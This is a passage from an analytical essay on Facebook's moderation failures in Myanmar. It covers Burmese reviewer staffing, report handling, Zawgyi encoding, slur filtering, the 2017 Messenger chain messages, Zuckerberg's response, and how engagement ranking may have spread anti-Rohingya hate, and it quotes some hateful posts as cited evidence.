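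The misleading button stayed in place for six years. In a 2020 policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organization, Rio suggests this was because activists' complaints went to policy staff, who had neither the training nor the authority to look for flaws in the product. The staff dealt with one post at a time, so even a successful complaint left the button unchanged.

A reported post then had to reach somebody who could read it. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy, reports that people in Myanmar were still asking Facebook in 2018 to make sure that posts from their country went to reviewers who knew the country. In 2017 Facebook also had no classifier (software trained to recognise a category of text, such as hate speech) for Burmese. Even a mediocre classifier can move likely threats to the front of the queue.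 Without one, a call to burn down a mosque could wait behind complaints about spam and former boyfriends.

### Who could read Burmese

Facebook hired its first Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2013. In 2014 it still had only one, a contractor in Dublin, according to employees' messages that Reuters read. He was presumably the man who didn't have his laptop in Sarah Wynn-Williams's account of the Mandalay riot. A second Burmese speaker started in early 2015, and later that year there were about four, in Dublin and Manila. Rio writes that Facebook went from two to four because of the November election.

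The Manila reviewers were part of an operation codenamed Project Honey Badger, which the professional services firm Accenture ran for Facebook. It covered many Asian countries and hired its first two Burmese speakers in about 2015. Before then, Manila staff who worked in English handled posts from Myanmar. One of them told Reuters that when they could not understand a possible case of hate speech, they said so, and "the client had to solve that". Facebook, the client, had one or two people in Dublin who could understand such posts.

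By 2016 the project had moved to Kuala Lumpur, because Accenture had persuaded Facebook that Burmese people would be easier to recruit there. Reviewers earned about $850 to $1,000 a month. They typically signed one-year contracts and agreed not to reveal that they worked for Facebook. Accenture told Reuters that the confidentiality was mainly to protect the privacy and security of its staff and clients. Accenture took about three years to get from two Burmese speakers to a team of about 60, although a Facebook official defended outsourcing by saying that specialist firms can expand quickly.

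CPL, a contractor in Dublin, required applicants to have the right to work in Ireland. As Rio points out, this favoured emigrants, many of whom had left Myanmar under military rule, before Facebook was common there. Although they could read Burmese, they might not know what a new insult meant. An advertisement for another job, "Myanmar Market Specialist", listed Burmese as ideal but not essential. Myanmar also has many other languages, including Shan and Mon. When WIRED asked whether Facebook had reviewers for them, a spokeswoman said the company worked with people familiar with a language when it had no reviewers of its own, and that no list of covered languages was available.

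Accounts differ on how many Burmese-language reviewers Facebook had in April 2018. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Myanmar activists that month that Facebook had "added dozens more Burmese language reviewers", in a letter printed in BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg Sent An Apology Letter About Myanmar*. Days later he told US senators that the company was hiring dozens more. *An Ugly Truth* says that Facebook had five Burmese speakers at the time, for 18 million users. Facebook's Mia Garlick declined to give WIRED an exact number, saying there were "dozens of reviewers now". Another Facebook official told Reuters that the total was "impossible to know".

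These figures may count different people. A former employee told Reuters that Dublin had three full-time Burmese speakers that April, so the five could include only staff at certain offices and not the contractors in Kuala Lumpur. If the five were everyone, Facebook found more than fifty others in about two months, after taking five years to find the first five. It seems more likely that dozens of contractors were already working. But they may not all have read Burmese, since Reuters says only that the 60 people at Honey Badger in June reviewed posts from users in Myanmar. Facebook could have settled the matter by publishing monthly counts.

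| Date | Reviewers | Where | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | Dublin | Reuters, from employees' messages |
| Early 2015 | 2 | Second location not given | Reuters, from employees' messages |
| Later in 2015 | About 4 | Dublin and Manila | Reuters |
| August 2017 | Unknown | | Facebook has not published a figure |
| April 2018 | 5 | Outside Myanmar | *An Ugly Truth* |
| April 2018 | "Dozens more" | Not given | Zuckerberg's letter |
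| June 2018 | About 60 | Kuala Lumpur | Reuters |
| June 2018 | Over 60 | Whole company | Su |

### The load on four reviewers

In 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million users in Myanmar and about four people to review their posts. Former reviewers in the region told Reuters that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day. At that rate, four people could review about 4,000 items a day, spending about 29 seconds on each over an eight-hour shift without a break. Facebook replied that it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

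Four thousand a day would be enough if no more than one user in 1,825 complained on a typical day. If the reviewers had weekends off, the average falls to about 2,900 a day and the limit to one user in about 2,550. Nobody outside the company knows how many complaints came in. But the arithmetic of a queue is unforgiving once the number of reports arriving each day, *r*, exceeds the number that reviewers can decide, *c*:

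$$\text{backlog after } t \text{ days} = (r - c)\,t$$

If 6,000 reports had come in each day against a capacity of 4,000, the backlog after a month would have been 60,000. Reviewed in order, a new complaint would have waited fifteen days, whereas the Mandalay riot broke out within days of the rumour. Two more reviewers would have stopped the backlog from growing. Without them, Facebook could let the queue grow, close reports unread, or pick out the urgent cases, which required a classifier it didn't have.

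Facebook was also thinly staffed elsewhere, though less so. Allan wrote in June 2017 that 4,500 people worldwide dealt with reported posts. With about two billion users, that was one person for every 440,000 users, four times the coverage Myanmar had in 2015. In a radio report carried by KPBS (2018), Jes Petersen, who ran Phandeeyar, compared Myanmar with Germany, where the law on hate speech was strict and Facebook had around 1,200 moderators. The same ratio would have given Myanmar more than 700. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the moderators in Germany handled only posts by Germans, but even a large error would leave Myanmar with far fewer moderators per user than Germany.

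### A decision in a few seconds

Reviewers who could read Burmese still had to judge posts out of context. Allan acknowledged that they could judge only the specific text or image in front of them. People whom BSR interviewed in 2018 asked Facebook to show reviewers the whole thread instead of a single comment. "We meet at seven" is harmless under a post about football but can be dangerous under one about a mosque. Former reviewers told Reuters that they sometimes had only a few seconds to decide, and that they were trained to leave a post up when in doubt. That rule is a reasonable way to protect free speech, but it leaves many posts up when reviewers are rushed and lack context.

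Facebook's rules also prevented it from removing some posts that activists wanted taken down. When activists reported a post urging Buddhist nationalists to attack a Muslim conference with bamboo sticks, Facebook decided that it did not meet the threshold for incitement to violence. Under its policy at the time, Facebook could show false stories to fewer people but would not remove them, even when they accused Muslims of hiding weapons in mosques. The company wanted the same rules everywhere, and activists say it feared that a stricter rule for Myanmar would restrict speech in other countries.

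Reviewers also judged each post by itself and paid little attention to who had written it. According to *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis*, Facebook restricted the monk Wirathu's use of its services as early as 2015, but he kept returning, and reviewers did not consider his earlier violations when they reviewed his pages.

A later case suggests that hiring alone would not have fixed this stage. In 2021, when Facebook had many more Burmese reviewers, four of them mistook a post about cutting off money to Myanmar's military for hate speech. The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to hear appeals against its decisions, overturned the post's removal and recommended giving reviewers the company's internal rules in the language of the posts they review.

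### Reports that nobody read

According to the activists, only a small fraction of Burmese reports reached a reviewer. Facebook often closed the others automatically and told the person who reported the post that it "doesn't go against our community standards".

Amnesty International interviewed six Rohingya refugees who had reported posts before and during the 2017 violence. Facebook either ignored them or told them the posts broke no rules. One, a community educator, said he had reported anti-Rohingya posts more than 100 times since 2014 without success. Another said she reported what she could, received the standard reply and cried.

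Someone who reports a post gets the same notice whether reviewers made a bad decision or never read the report. But when Rio and her colleagues tested the tool after the June 2017 meeting, many replies came within minutes of the 48-hour mark, which looks more like the effect of a deadline than of people working through a queue.

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) found a similar pattern. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group identified 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. After a month, 132 had disappeared, and the group reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook accepted three reports, rejected 89 and never answered eight. Most rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group reported the post.

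The 3% acceptance rate understates how well the tool works in general, because the group tested it only on posts that had already stayed up for a month. The timing is harder to explain, and the group doesn't know the cause but mentions batch processing as a possibility. If Facebook had released all its decisions in batches, the acceptances should have clustered at the same hours, but they did not. An automatic deadline is the simplest explanation, though the evidence against batching is weak because the test produced only 16 successful reports and appeals.

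The notices misled users and may also have misled Facebook. Suppose that 10,000 reports arrive in a week and 6,000 concern posts that break the rules. Reviewers open 2,000 at random, confirm 1,200 violations and remove those posts. Facebook closes the other 8,000 as "no violation". If its internal statistics count reports the way it described them to users, only 12% will appear justified, when the true share is 60%. A manager who saw that figure would reasonably conclude that people in Myanmar complained too easily.

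Suppose that a year later many users have given up on reporting, and only 4,000 reports arrive each week, of which 60% are still justified. Reviewers again open 2,000 and confirm 1,200, so the share of reports that the company counts as justified rises to 30%, while the total number of reports falls by more than half. From these figures, hatred appears to be declining and reporting improving, although the only change is that users report less.

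If Facebook kept a separate internal count of the reports it closed unread, somebody there could have seen how few it was reading, and the notices were knowingly false. Otherwise, it was discarding its best evidence of harm. In 2014 its staff had told activists that people in Myanmar were not reporting enough. In 2018 Su agreed that the rate of reporting was low, but blamed the company's own tools and font display problems as well as users' unfamiliarity with the rules.

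### One word in two encodings

A computer stores text as a series of numbers called code points, and a font turns them into shapes on the screen. Unicode is a standard that assigns a number to each letter and sets the order in which the numbers are stored. ATypI's *Scripts in Transition* (2026) recounts that when many people in Myanmar began going online, Unicode did not fully support Burmese, so most relied on Zawgyi, a locally developed alternative. Zawgyi uses the same range of numbers as Unicode but gives many of them different meanings.

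The word ကြော့, an example from Surf Wiki's *Zawgyi font*, has five code points in either system:

| Position | Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 (the consonant က) | 1031 (the vowel sign ေ) |
| 2 | 103C (the curl around the consonant) | 107E (the same curl, in a wide version) |
| 3 | 1031 (the vowel sign ေ) | 1000 (the consonant က) |
| 4 | 102C | 102C |
| 5 | 1037 | 1037 |

The vowel sign appears to the left of the consonant but is pronounced after it. Unicode stores characters in the order they are spoken, while Zawgyi stores them in the order they appear on the screen. Zawgyi also uses the number 107E in this word, which Unicode assigns to a letter of the Shan language. A Zawgyi phone or a Unicode phone displays its own version of the word correctly but shows nonsense when it receives the other version. A program comparing the two versions finds that three of the five positions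 differ.

Zawgyi also allows the same word to be encoded in several ways. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* (September 2019) compares it to a system in which CAT and CTA look the same on the screen. If a word has three places where a typist can choose between two alternatives that look the same, it has eight possible Zawgyi versions as well as the Unicode one. A search for one of these nine versions misses the other eight, and so does a list of banned slurs that contains only one.

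Classifiers have the same difficulty, though less obviously. They learn from examples that people have labelled, and they learn little from Unicode examples about the same words in Zawgyi. Facebook had few Burmese reviewers to label posts, and the labels they produced were split between the two encodings. A Facebook official admitted to Reuters in 2018 that the company's systems had trouble interpreting Burmese because of the fonts.

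Other companies had the same problem. *Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018) describes how Zawgyi broke Google's search and how Google's engineers repaired it. Facebook adopted the software library that Google had released to handle Zawgyi, and around autumn 2018 it began converting all text to Unicode before passing it to its classifiers.

To convert a post, Facebook first has to work out which encoding its author used. It trained a model on public posts whose encoding it already knew, and the model estimates how likely a given series of code points is in each system. In effect it compares two probabilities:

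$$\frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{Zawgyi})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{Unicode})}$$

The ratio is very high in the example above because the Zawgyi version begins with a vowel sign, and properly typed Unicode text does not. Short comments may contain no such clue, and Facebook's engineers say detection is less accurate for short texts.

Facebook also has to know which encoding the reader's phone uses. Its app draws a test string and measures the width, because two code points that merge into one character under one encoding stay separate under the other. If the author's encoding and the reader's differ, Facebook converts the text before displaying it. The company finished adding this conversion to Facebook and Messenger in September 2019, just before Myanmar's official switch to Unicode on 1 October. Saw Aung Myin (2025) says in a petition update that Facebook has since switched off the automatic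 conversion.

The delay is hard to justify on technical grounds. Zawgyi had been the usual way to write Burmese online since before Facebook had many users in Myanmar, and the company had used a cruder converter before it adopted Google's library.

### Slur lists and the word "kalar"

In May 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained the word *kalar* (ကုလား) and suspending the people who wrote them. The word refers to people of South Asian origin, and Buddhist nationalists use it as a slur against Muslims. The removals are Facebook's best-known failure with automatic removal in Myanmar, and encoding does not explain them. Both encodings store the word identically, so even a crude filter could find it.

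The word is also part of many harmless ones. *Kalar pae* means chickpea or split pea, according to Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017), and *kalar htaing* means chair. EFF's *Who Owns a Word?* reports that a user named Yarzar Soe-Oo said Facebook suspended him for a joke about eating bean soup while sitting in a chair. Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry* reports that dozens of people said they were temporarily banned.

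WIRED reports that Facebook had not told the activists who were helping it find dangerous posts that the removals were coming, and that angry users blamed them. Any of the activists could have pointed out that the removals would catch posts about chickpeas. Allan wrote that Facebook had looked at how people's use of the word was changing and decided to remove it only when somebody used it as an attack. He said the company had had trouble enforcing this, but after further examination had "been able to get it right".

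Facebook could easily have exempted the words for chickpea and chair, but exempting every compound that contained the slur would have let some insults through. The Burmese for camel is *kalar aot*, and people called the Rohingya camels as a pun on the slur. A word filter could not have blocked that insult without also blocking posts about real camels. Other people attacked the Rohingya without using a slur. One of the activists' examples reads "The 'Bengalis' will cause the extinction of the Myanmar race". "Bengali" is an ordinary word, which officials and newspapers also used for the Rohingya to imply that they were foreigners. A word filter that caught that post would also have removed much of the country's news.

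Machine translation could not replace people who read Burmese. Reuters found a post from August 2017 that began "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar" and went on to say that none should be left alive. Facebook's translation feature turned the whole post into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The error shows how little an employee who didn't read Burmese could have learned by pressing the translate button. But the feature was new in 2018, and the company said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the error is not evidence of what anyone at Facebook saw in 2017. Facebook withdrew the feature after Reuters reported the error (The Star, *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report*, 2018).

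According to Su, Facebook itself found 13% of the posts it removed for hate speech in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, and the rest came from reports. Rio estimated that this 13% was at most 2,000 to 3,000 posts a month, based on the number of posts Facebook removed in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018.

The percentage is also easy to misread, because it covers only the posts that Facebook removed. If 100,000 hateful posts were online and the company found 130 itself and removed 1,000 in total, it could report 13% while leaving 99% of the hateful posts online. A more useful measure is recall, the share of all harmful posts that a system catches. To estimate it, somebody has to read a random sample of posts and count the harmful ones. At the pace that former reviewers described, one Burmese reader could have read 5,000 posts in a week. If 1% of all posts were hateful, a sample of that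 size would have estimated the share to within about 0.3 percentage points. Facebook has never published such a count for Myanmar.

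## The Messenger chain messages of September 2017

In the first week of September 2017, while soldiers were burning villages in Rakhine State, people elsewhere in Myanmar began receiving warnings on Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. One message told Buddhists that Muslims would attack on 11 September. Another told Muslims to expect violence from Buddhist nationalists on the same date, according to the journalist Paul Mozur's *Groups in Myanmar fire back at Zuckerberg* (2018). The message to Buddhists was a chain letter. A teacher in Mandalay, Tin Win, received it and told his family to stay indoors that day, according to The New York Times' *A War of Words Puts Facebook at the Center* (2017).

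The rumour was easy to believe because the office of the army's commander-in-chief had warned on 5 September that Rohingya insurgents might attack Yangon, Mandalay and other cities (Karen News, *Security Tightened in Myawaddy to Quell Public Fear*, 2017). The army may also have written the messages. The New York Times' *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar's Military* cites two people who said military intelligence had sent them to both sides from popular accounts disguised as news sites and celebrity fan pages. The sources were anonymous and the military did not respond to questions, so this is plausible but unproven. It would explain why many recipients said they did not know the sender.

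Senders chose who received these warnings on Messenger, and each recipient decided whether to forward them, so Facebook's ranking system did not determine who saw them. Ranking may have helped the disguised accounts collect followers earlier, but the episode is mainly a test of whether Facebook could notice an alarm and act on it.

### The June meeting and the route for urgent warnings

Three months earlier, activists had asked Facebook for a better way to raise such an alarm. They were still sending urgent cases to individual employees by email, chat apps and the private Facebook group. When a company delegation met Phandeeyar, MIDO and other groups in Myanmar in June 2017, Victoire Rio told the delegates that the groups needed "a much better escalation mechanism", as she later recalled to Amnesty International. The activists wanted more people to contact, an agreed procedure for emergencies,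 and staff who knew Burmese and could decide a case without waiting for a translator.

The manager in charge of escalations, whom the activists met in Yangon, advised them to file an ordinary user report alongside each message to staff. He said reviewers dealt with user reports within six hours on average. According to *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis*, the activists' own data later showed a median closer to 48 hours, counting only reports that seemed to have been reviewed.

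The average and the median cannot describe the same reports. If half of all reports take 48 hours or longer, the average must be at least 24 hours, even if reviewers answer the rest instantly. The manager may have been quoting a worldwide average, on which the few reports from Myanmar would have little effect. The manager's average made a separate emergency route seem less necessary than it was.

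Alarms raised in the evening also had to wait for staff in Australia, where Facebook managed the Myanmar market. In September, 9:00 p.m. in Yangon is 12:30 a.m. in Sydney. But it is 3:30 p.m. in Dublin, where some of Facebook's Burmese-speaking reviewers worked, and 7:30 a.m. at headquarters in California. Facebook could have removed most of the overnight delay with a rota and a shared inbox.

### The weekend of 9 September

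Rio, then Phandeeyar's social impact director, emailed Facebook on Saturday 9 September to warn that the Messenger campaign could set off violence across the country. By the activists' account, she barely got a response. The messages had already been circulating widely for three days, Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) later wrote in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg.

People who received a message during those three days could not report it through Messenger, which had no reporting function in Myanmar. The manager's advice in June was therefore useless here. Even if Messenger had offered the same tool as the rest of Facebook, the company would typically have answered a report filed on Saturday on Monday 11 September, the day of the supposed attacks.

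Rio's warning nevertheless reached Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and may have done so quickly. He recalled getting a phone call about the messages on a Saturday morning. Saturday morning in California is Saturday night in Myanmar, so if he had the day right, the warning took about a day to get from Yangon to him. The activists wrote that it reached him more than four days after the messages first appeared. Both accounts can be true if the first messages went out on Tuesday 5 September, the day of the army's warning, and had spread widely by Wednesday.

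On this reading, most of the delay came before anyone at Facebook knew about the messages. The activists attributed the eventual speed of the response to luck, because the groups happened to have a confident English speaker who knew senior people at the company. Facebook's reporting tools gave users no way to mark a case as urgent, and as far as the activists knew, the company had no Burmese-speaking employee whom monitors in Myanmar could contact directly. Nobody told Rio that her warning had reached Zuckerberg until Facebook staff next visited Myanmar, in December.

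The government's information committee responded late on Saturday by asking people not to let anyone incite them and to report anyone who tried, according to Xinhua's *Myanmar gov't vows to take action against instigation for violence* (2017). In Myawaddy, on the Thai border, a team of a hundred soldiers, police, militia members, clergy and residents began extra patrols that day.

On Sunday evening a crowd attacked a Muslim butcher's house in Taungdwingyi, a town in central Myanmar. About 70 people took part at first, and some 400 villagers joined later. They marched on a mosque, where police dispersed them with rubber bullets at about eight o'clock, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar mob attacks Muslim home, marches on mosque* (2017). If Zuckerberg remembers the day correctly, he had known about the messages for less than 24 hours by then.

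The open letter blames the messages for at least three violent incidents, none of which involved bloodshed. WIRED describes two of them, an attempt to burn down an Islamic school and the ransacking of Muslim shops and houses in a central Myanmar town that may have been Taungdwingyi. The evidence that the messages caused the ransacking is thin. Radio Free Asia's report does not mention them, and one attacker reportedly said that the crowd was angry about events in Rakhine. A mob could have formed without the messages, since the army's warning and news of the fighting were circulating at the same time. There is stronger evidence that the messages frightened people. The groups said that the messages paralysed major cities (Roose and Mozur, *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here’s His Apology*, 2018).

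### When the messages stopped

It is less clear when or how Facebook stopped the messages. David Madden told PBS Frontline that they circulated for three or four days and came down "reasonably quickly" once local groups had flagged them. That would mean Facebook acted on about 9 or 10 September. But according to BusinessLIVE's *Myanmar activists get Mark Zuckerberg’s attention in fight against Facebook hate speech* (2018), Facebook took three days to act after the activists reported the messages, which would be 12 September, a day too late.

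Madden's version is more likely. In the open letter, the three days come before Rio's email, and BusinessLIVE may have moved them to after it. BusinessLIVE reports that Zuckerberg acknowledged the three-day delay in his apology, but his email does not mention it. But WIRED reports that the groups waited days for a response, and Roose and Mozur say they barraged employees with appeals until the company stepped in. These accounts are compatible with Madden's if Facebook blocked the messages fairly soon but left the people who reported them without a proper answer.

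With a chain letter, a few hours' delay costs much more late in its spread than early on. Suppose that the number of people reached doubles every twelve hours. If it begins at $N_0$, then after $t$ hours it is

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/12}$$

If its reach doubled every 12 hours, a message that had reached 1,000 people on Wednesday evening would reach 64,000 by Saturday evening. Waiting eight and a half hours from then for the workday to start in Sydney would let it reach about 41,000 more, compared with about 630 for the same wait on Wednesday. This doubling time is invented, and real chain letters slow down as they run out of new readers. But the activists roughly estimated that the messages reached thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands, before Zuckerberg heard of them, which is consistent with growth on this scale.

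The rumour could have kept spreading even if the messages on Messenger had been stopped. Madden describes Viber as the most popular messaging service in Myanmar, and Xinhua reported rumours spreading by mobile phone messages as well as social media. The activists credited interfaith and peacebuilding groups with preventing bloodshed, and the patrols may have helped. Nobody has shown how much Facebook's intervention contributed.

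### Removing one copy at a time

To stop a chain letter, a company has to find all its copies, and Facebook was bad at this even with public posts. Deleting a post also removes its content from shares made with Facebook's share button, because they point back to the original. But if someone copies the text into a new post, Facebook stores it separately, with no link to the first. People in Myanmar usually passed posts on by copying and pasting, and the activists told Facebook that some people did so deliberately to get around removals. Staff still left it to the activists to find the other copies and send links.

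A computer can do this search with little computation. It converts each text into a short string of characters called a hash, then looks for matching hashes. Identical texts always produce the same hash. The two encodings of Burmese would not have prevented matches, because pasting reproduces the original code points exactly. Changing a single word would defeat exact matching, but software can also look for nearly identical texts. Facebook already used a similar idea elsewhere. In December 2016 it had announced, with Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, a shared database of hashes for terrorist images and videos.

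Only Facebook could have searched for the copies on Messenger, because activists can look for duplicates of public posts but not of private messages. Messenger did not yet encrypt ordinary messages end to end in 2017, so the company's computers could have compared them. Strangers sending the same text to large numbers of people is a suspicious pattern in any language, and software could have detected it without understanding Burmese. The activists made this point in the open letter. They added that Facebook's data staff should be able to trace the first senders and identify repeat offenders, but that their own contact had mostly been with the policy team. They also said that Facebook had not answered their offers to help design a lasting solution.

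### The interview of April 2018

Zuckerberg told the story publicly in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which Vox published on 2 April 2018 as *Mark Zuckerberg on Facebook’s hardest year, and what comes next*. Klein asked whether Facebook was too big to manage in countries such as Myanmar, and quoted a Human Rights Watch official who compared the company to "an absentee landlord". Zuckerberg replied that Myanmar had received a lot of attention inside the company. He described the phone call and the parallel messages, and said "our systems detect that that's going on" and that Facebook had stopped the messages from going through.

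Zuckerberg did not say whether "systems" meant software or people. Facebook needed some technical means of blocking the messages, so the second half of his claim may be accurate. But the company had learned of the messages from Rio and her colleagues.

Six Myanmar organizations answered on 5 April with their open letter. "We believe your system, in this case, was us," they wrote, "and we were far from systematic." They said that seven months later Facebook had still not told them what had happened to the messages or what it would do differently next time. It had also not responded to many of the points they raised in a December 2017 briefing.

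Madden was alarmed that the head of the company believed its systems had worked. Zuckerberg may have known about the activists and spoken loosely. But if he really thought that software had caught the messages, his staff had passed the warning up to him without telling him that outsiders had found them. Without knowing that the company had depended on an email from Rio, he would have had little reason to ask what would have happened if she had been unavailable, or to change anything.

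### The apology

Facebook first responded through a spokesperson, who said the company was sorry that Zuckerberg had not made it clearer that civil society groups reported the messages first. In the same statement, which Mozur quotes, the spokesperson conceded that "we should have been faster". Zuckerberg then emailed the activists from his personal address the day after their letter. In the text that The New York Times printed, he apologized for "not being sufficiently clear" about their organizations' role, but not for the delay.

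Zuckerberg explained that he had meant to draw attention to the artificial intelligence Facebook was building to find abusive posts before users reported them. These messages were an odd example, since people had found them and Facebook had no Burmese classifier in 2017. He also promised a better way to report conversations in Messenger and said that a product team was now working on Myanmar's particular problems. The activists had been asking for product staff for years. They were less impressed by the promise of "dozens more" Burmese reviewers, which, according to WIRED, Facebook had repeated so often that it became a running joke among people who worked in technology in Myanmar.

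The groups thanked Zuckerberg for writing personally, but replied that he had listed Facebook's efforts when they cared about the results. The New York Times also printed their questions. They asked how many reports Facebook had received from Myanmar in March 2018, what share had led to removals, and how many had taken longer than 48 hours. They also asked how many full-time Burmese reviewers Facebook had, and what it had done about duplicate posts since the December briefing.

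Rio gave an example of the duplicates. In December 2017, users circulated a list of Rohingya community leaders and activists "to be assassinated", and her colleagues reported it. On 9 April 2018, the day before Zuckerberg testified in the US Senate, she told BuzzFeed News that at least 20 public copies were still online. BuzzFeed's reporters searched Facebook that day and found posts from December calling for activists to be killed.

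## Whether Facebook's ranking system added to the violence

Facebook failed to remove some posts that called for murder. The Myanmar activists also accused the company of spreading such posts to more people. In *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis*, they argue that dangerous posts provoked strong reactions, and that Facebook's software promoted the posts because those reactions kept people on the site.

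The accusation combines three claims: that hatred of the Rohingya was present on Facebook, that ranking spread it further than it would otherwise have gone, and that this extra spread led to more violence. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third. To test the second, researchers have to compare the ranked feed with an alternative, usually a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the people and pages a user follows.

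Suppose that people saw hateful posts $V$ times with ranking and would have seen them $V_0$ times in a chronological feed, and that a share $s$ of the violence would not have happened without those posts. If every view did equal harm, ranking's share of the violence would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{V_0}{V}\right) s$$

Nobody has measured how much ranking raised views of anti-Rohingya posts in Myanmar, or how much of the violence those posts accounted for. As a hypothetical example, if ranking raised views by half, it was responsible for a third of them, and if the posts accounted for a tenth of the violence, ranking accounted for about 3% of it. Myanmar's forces killed about 10,000 Rohingya, so that share would be more than 300 people, yet few statistical studies could detect an effect that small.

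### Hatred on Facebook

Few people who studied Burmese Facebook in those years dispute the first claim. In 2018 the researcher Raymond Serrato analysed about 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of Ma Ba Tha supporters. The Guardian's report on his work, quoted in Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), said that activity spiked on 24 and 25 August 2017, when Rohingya insurgents attacked, and that interactions with posts rose by 200%.

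The timing does not show that the posts caused the army's operation, since the insurgents' attack could have set off both. It also does not distinguish the effect of ranking from that of ordinary interest, since members of a nationalist group would have posted a lot that week however Facebook ranked their posts.

The military posted both openly and in secret. On 1 September 2017, a post on the page of its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, included the claim that "our country has no Rohingya race". By the end of the year that page had over 1.3 million followers and his office's page had over 2.7 million. As many as 700 people also worked shifts running pages and accounts that hid their connection to the military, according to a New York Times investigation discussed in *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar* (Douek, 2018). Paul Mozur, who reported the story, said researchers estimated that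 two-thirds of the hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar began with the military. Douek points out that nobody can know how much of the remaining third people would have written without the propaganda.

These sources show that hateful posts were common and that powerful people wrote many of them. Because researchers looked where they expected to find hatred, the sources do not show how much of an ordinary feed was hateful. An aid worker whom Amnesty International calls Michael remembered hatred and disinformation as "all that was on people's news feeds". He was surely exaggerating, but no one has published a count of what ordinary feeds contained.

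New America's *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar* argues that mainstream views in Myanmar were already "deeply racist and exclusionary". If so, a chronological feed would have contained a lot of hatred too. Most people whom Whitten-Woodring and colleagues interviewed there said they preferred sources that confirmed their views, so some users would have sought out hateful posts.

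### Engagement weights

The case for the second claim starts with how Facebook weighted reactions. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that, from 2017, the company's formula gave an emoji reaction, whether a heart or an angry face, five times the weight of a like. A post with a thousand angry reactions could therefore outrank one with several thousand likes.

Much of the other evidence comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to the US Congress in 2021. In a December 2019 post called "We are Responsible for Viral Content", an employee explains that ranking used separate predictions of what a user would react to and what they would share. A comment saying that the user hated a post could count in the post's favour. The employee also says that removing the sharing predictions in recent experiments had reduced misinformation and hate,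 by the company's measures.

Those experiments are the strongest evidence in the documents that Amnesty International quotes, because they compared one way of ranking with another. The passage does not give the size of the improvement or the countries involved. Its author also writes that "the honest answer is we don't know" what happens when viral posts reach places where people already believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups.

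Amnesty International gives more prominence to a comment that an employee left on an internal document in August 2019. The employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement helped hate speech to flourish. The employee may well have known the research, but the comment was not itself a study.

According to another document, from about July 2019, even inaccurate classifiers gave Facebook staff a decent sense of whether a ranking change was increasing hate speech. This is plausible because a classifier's mistakes affect the counts before and after a change in much the same way. Facebook had no Burmese classifier in 2017, so it presumably could not have run even this rough check on Burmese posts.

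Facebook's researchers had also published two relevant studies before the army's campaign. In a 2012 experiment, they reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 users, whose own posts then shifted in the same direction by about one word in a thousand. A 2015 study found that ranking modestly reduced the political news American users saw from the opposing side. Amnesty International argues that such research should have alerted the company to the danger in Myanmar. The research showed that ranking changed what people saw, but neither study dealt with ethnic hatred, and an executive could have read both without recognizing a danger in Rakhine.

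### The Panzagar stickers

In March 2014 Myanmar activists launched Panzagar, or "flower speech", a campaign against online hatred. Later that year Facebook released a pack of stickers for it, with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post as comments under hateful posts. Facebook had only just introduced stickers in comments in the United States and made an exception so the campaign could use them. The company regularly praised the campaign as an example of how to answer hate speech.

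According to *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis*, stickers carried significant weight in the ranking formula, so using them to oppose a post helped to spread it. In the invented example of the fish curry and the rumour, the rumour scored 0.59 when 5% of viewers commented on it. If another 2% add a flower sticker, and Facebook counts a sticker as an ordinary comment, the score rises to 0.69:

$$1(0.04) + 5(0.07) + 10(0.03) = 0.69$$

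The rumour then appears higher in other people's feeds, where more well-meaning users see it and add stickers. David Madden told Amnesty International that people with stickers "couldn't beat the algorithm".

This story rests on the activists' observations. Facebook has not published how much weight its ranking system gave a sticker, and nobody has measured how much further the posts spread. But the mechanism matches the employee's account of hostile comments in 2019, and the activists had no obvious reason to invent a story that makes their own campaign look counterproductive. Facebook could have avoided the problem by giving this one sticker pack a weight of zero.

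### Recommended groups and videos

The most quoted internal finding comes from a 2016 Facebook presentation about Germany, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2020. The presentation found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. It also said that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly the features "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". It is unclear from the quoted sentence whether the 64% covers only the German groups, but the presentation was not a study of Myanmar.

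The 64% figure probably overstates how many joins the tools caused, because some people would have found the groups without them. If half of the people who joined through the tools would have joined anyway, removing the recommendations would have cut joins by 32%, still a large reduction from changing two features.

People in Myanmar began joining Facebook groups in large numbers in 2014. Victoire Rio told Amnesty International that her biggest concern was groups and pages for particular towns, where people spread claims that Muslims were about to attack and mentioned local landmarks to make the claims believable. Nobody has published the share of group members who joined because Facebook suggested the group.

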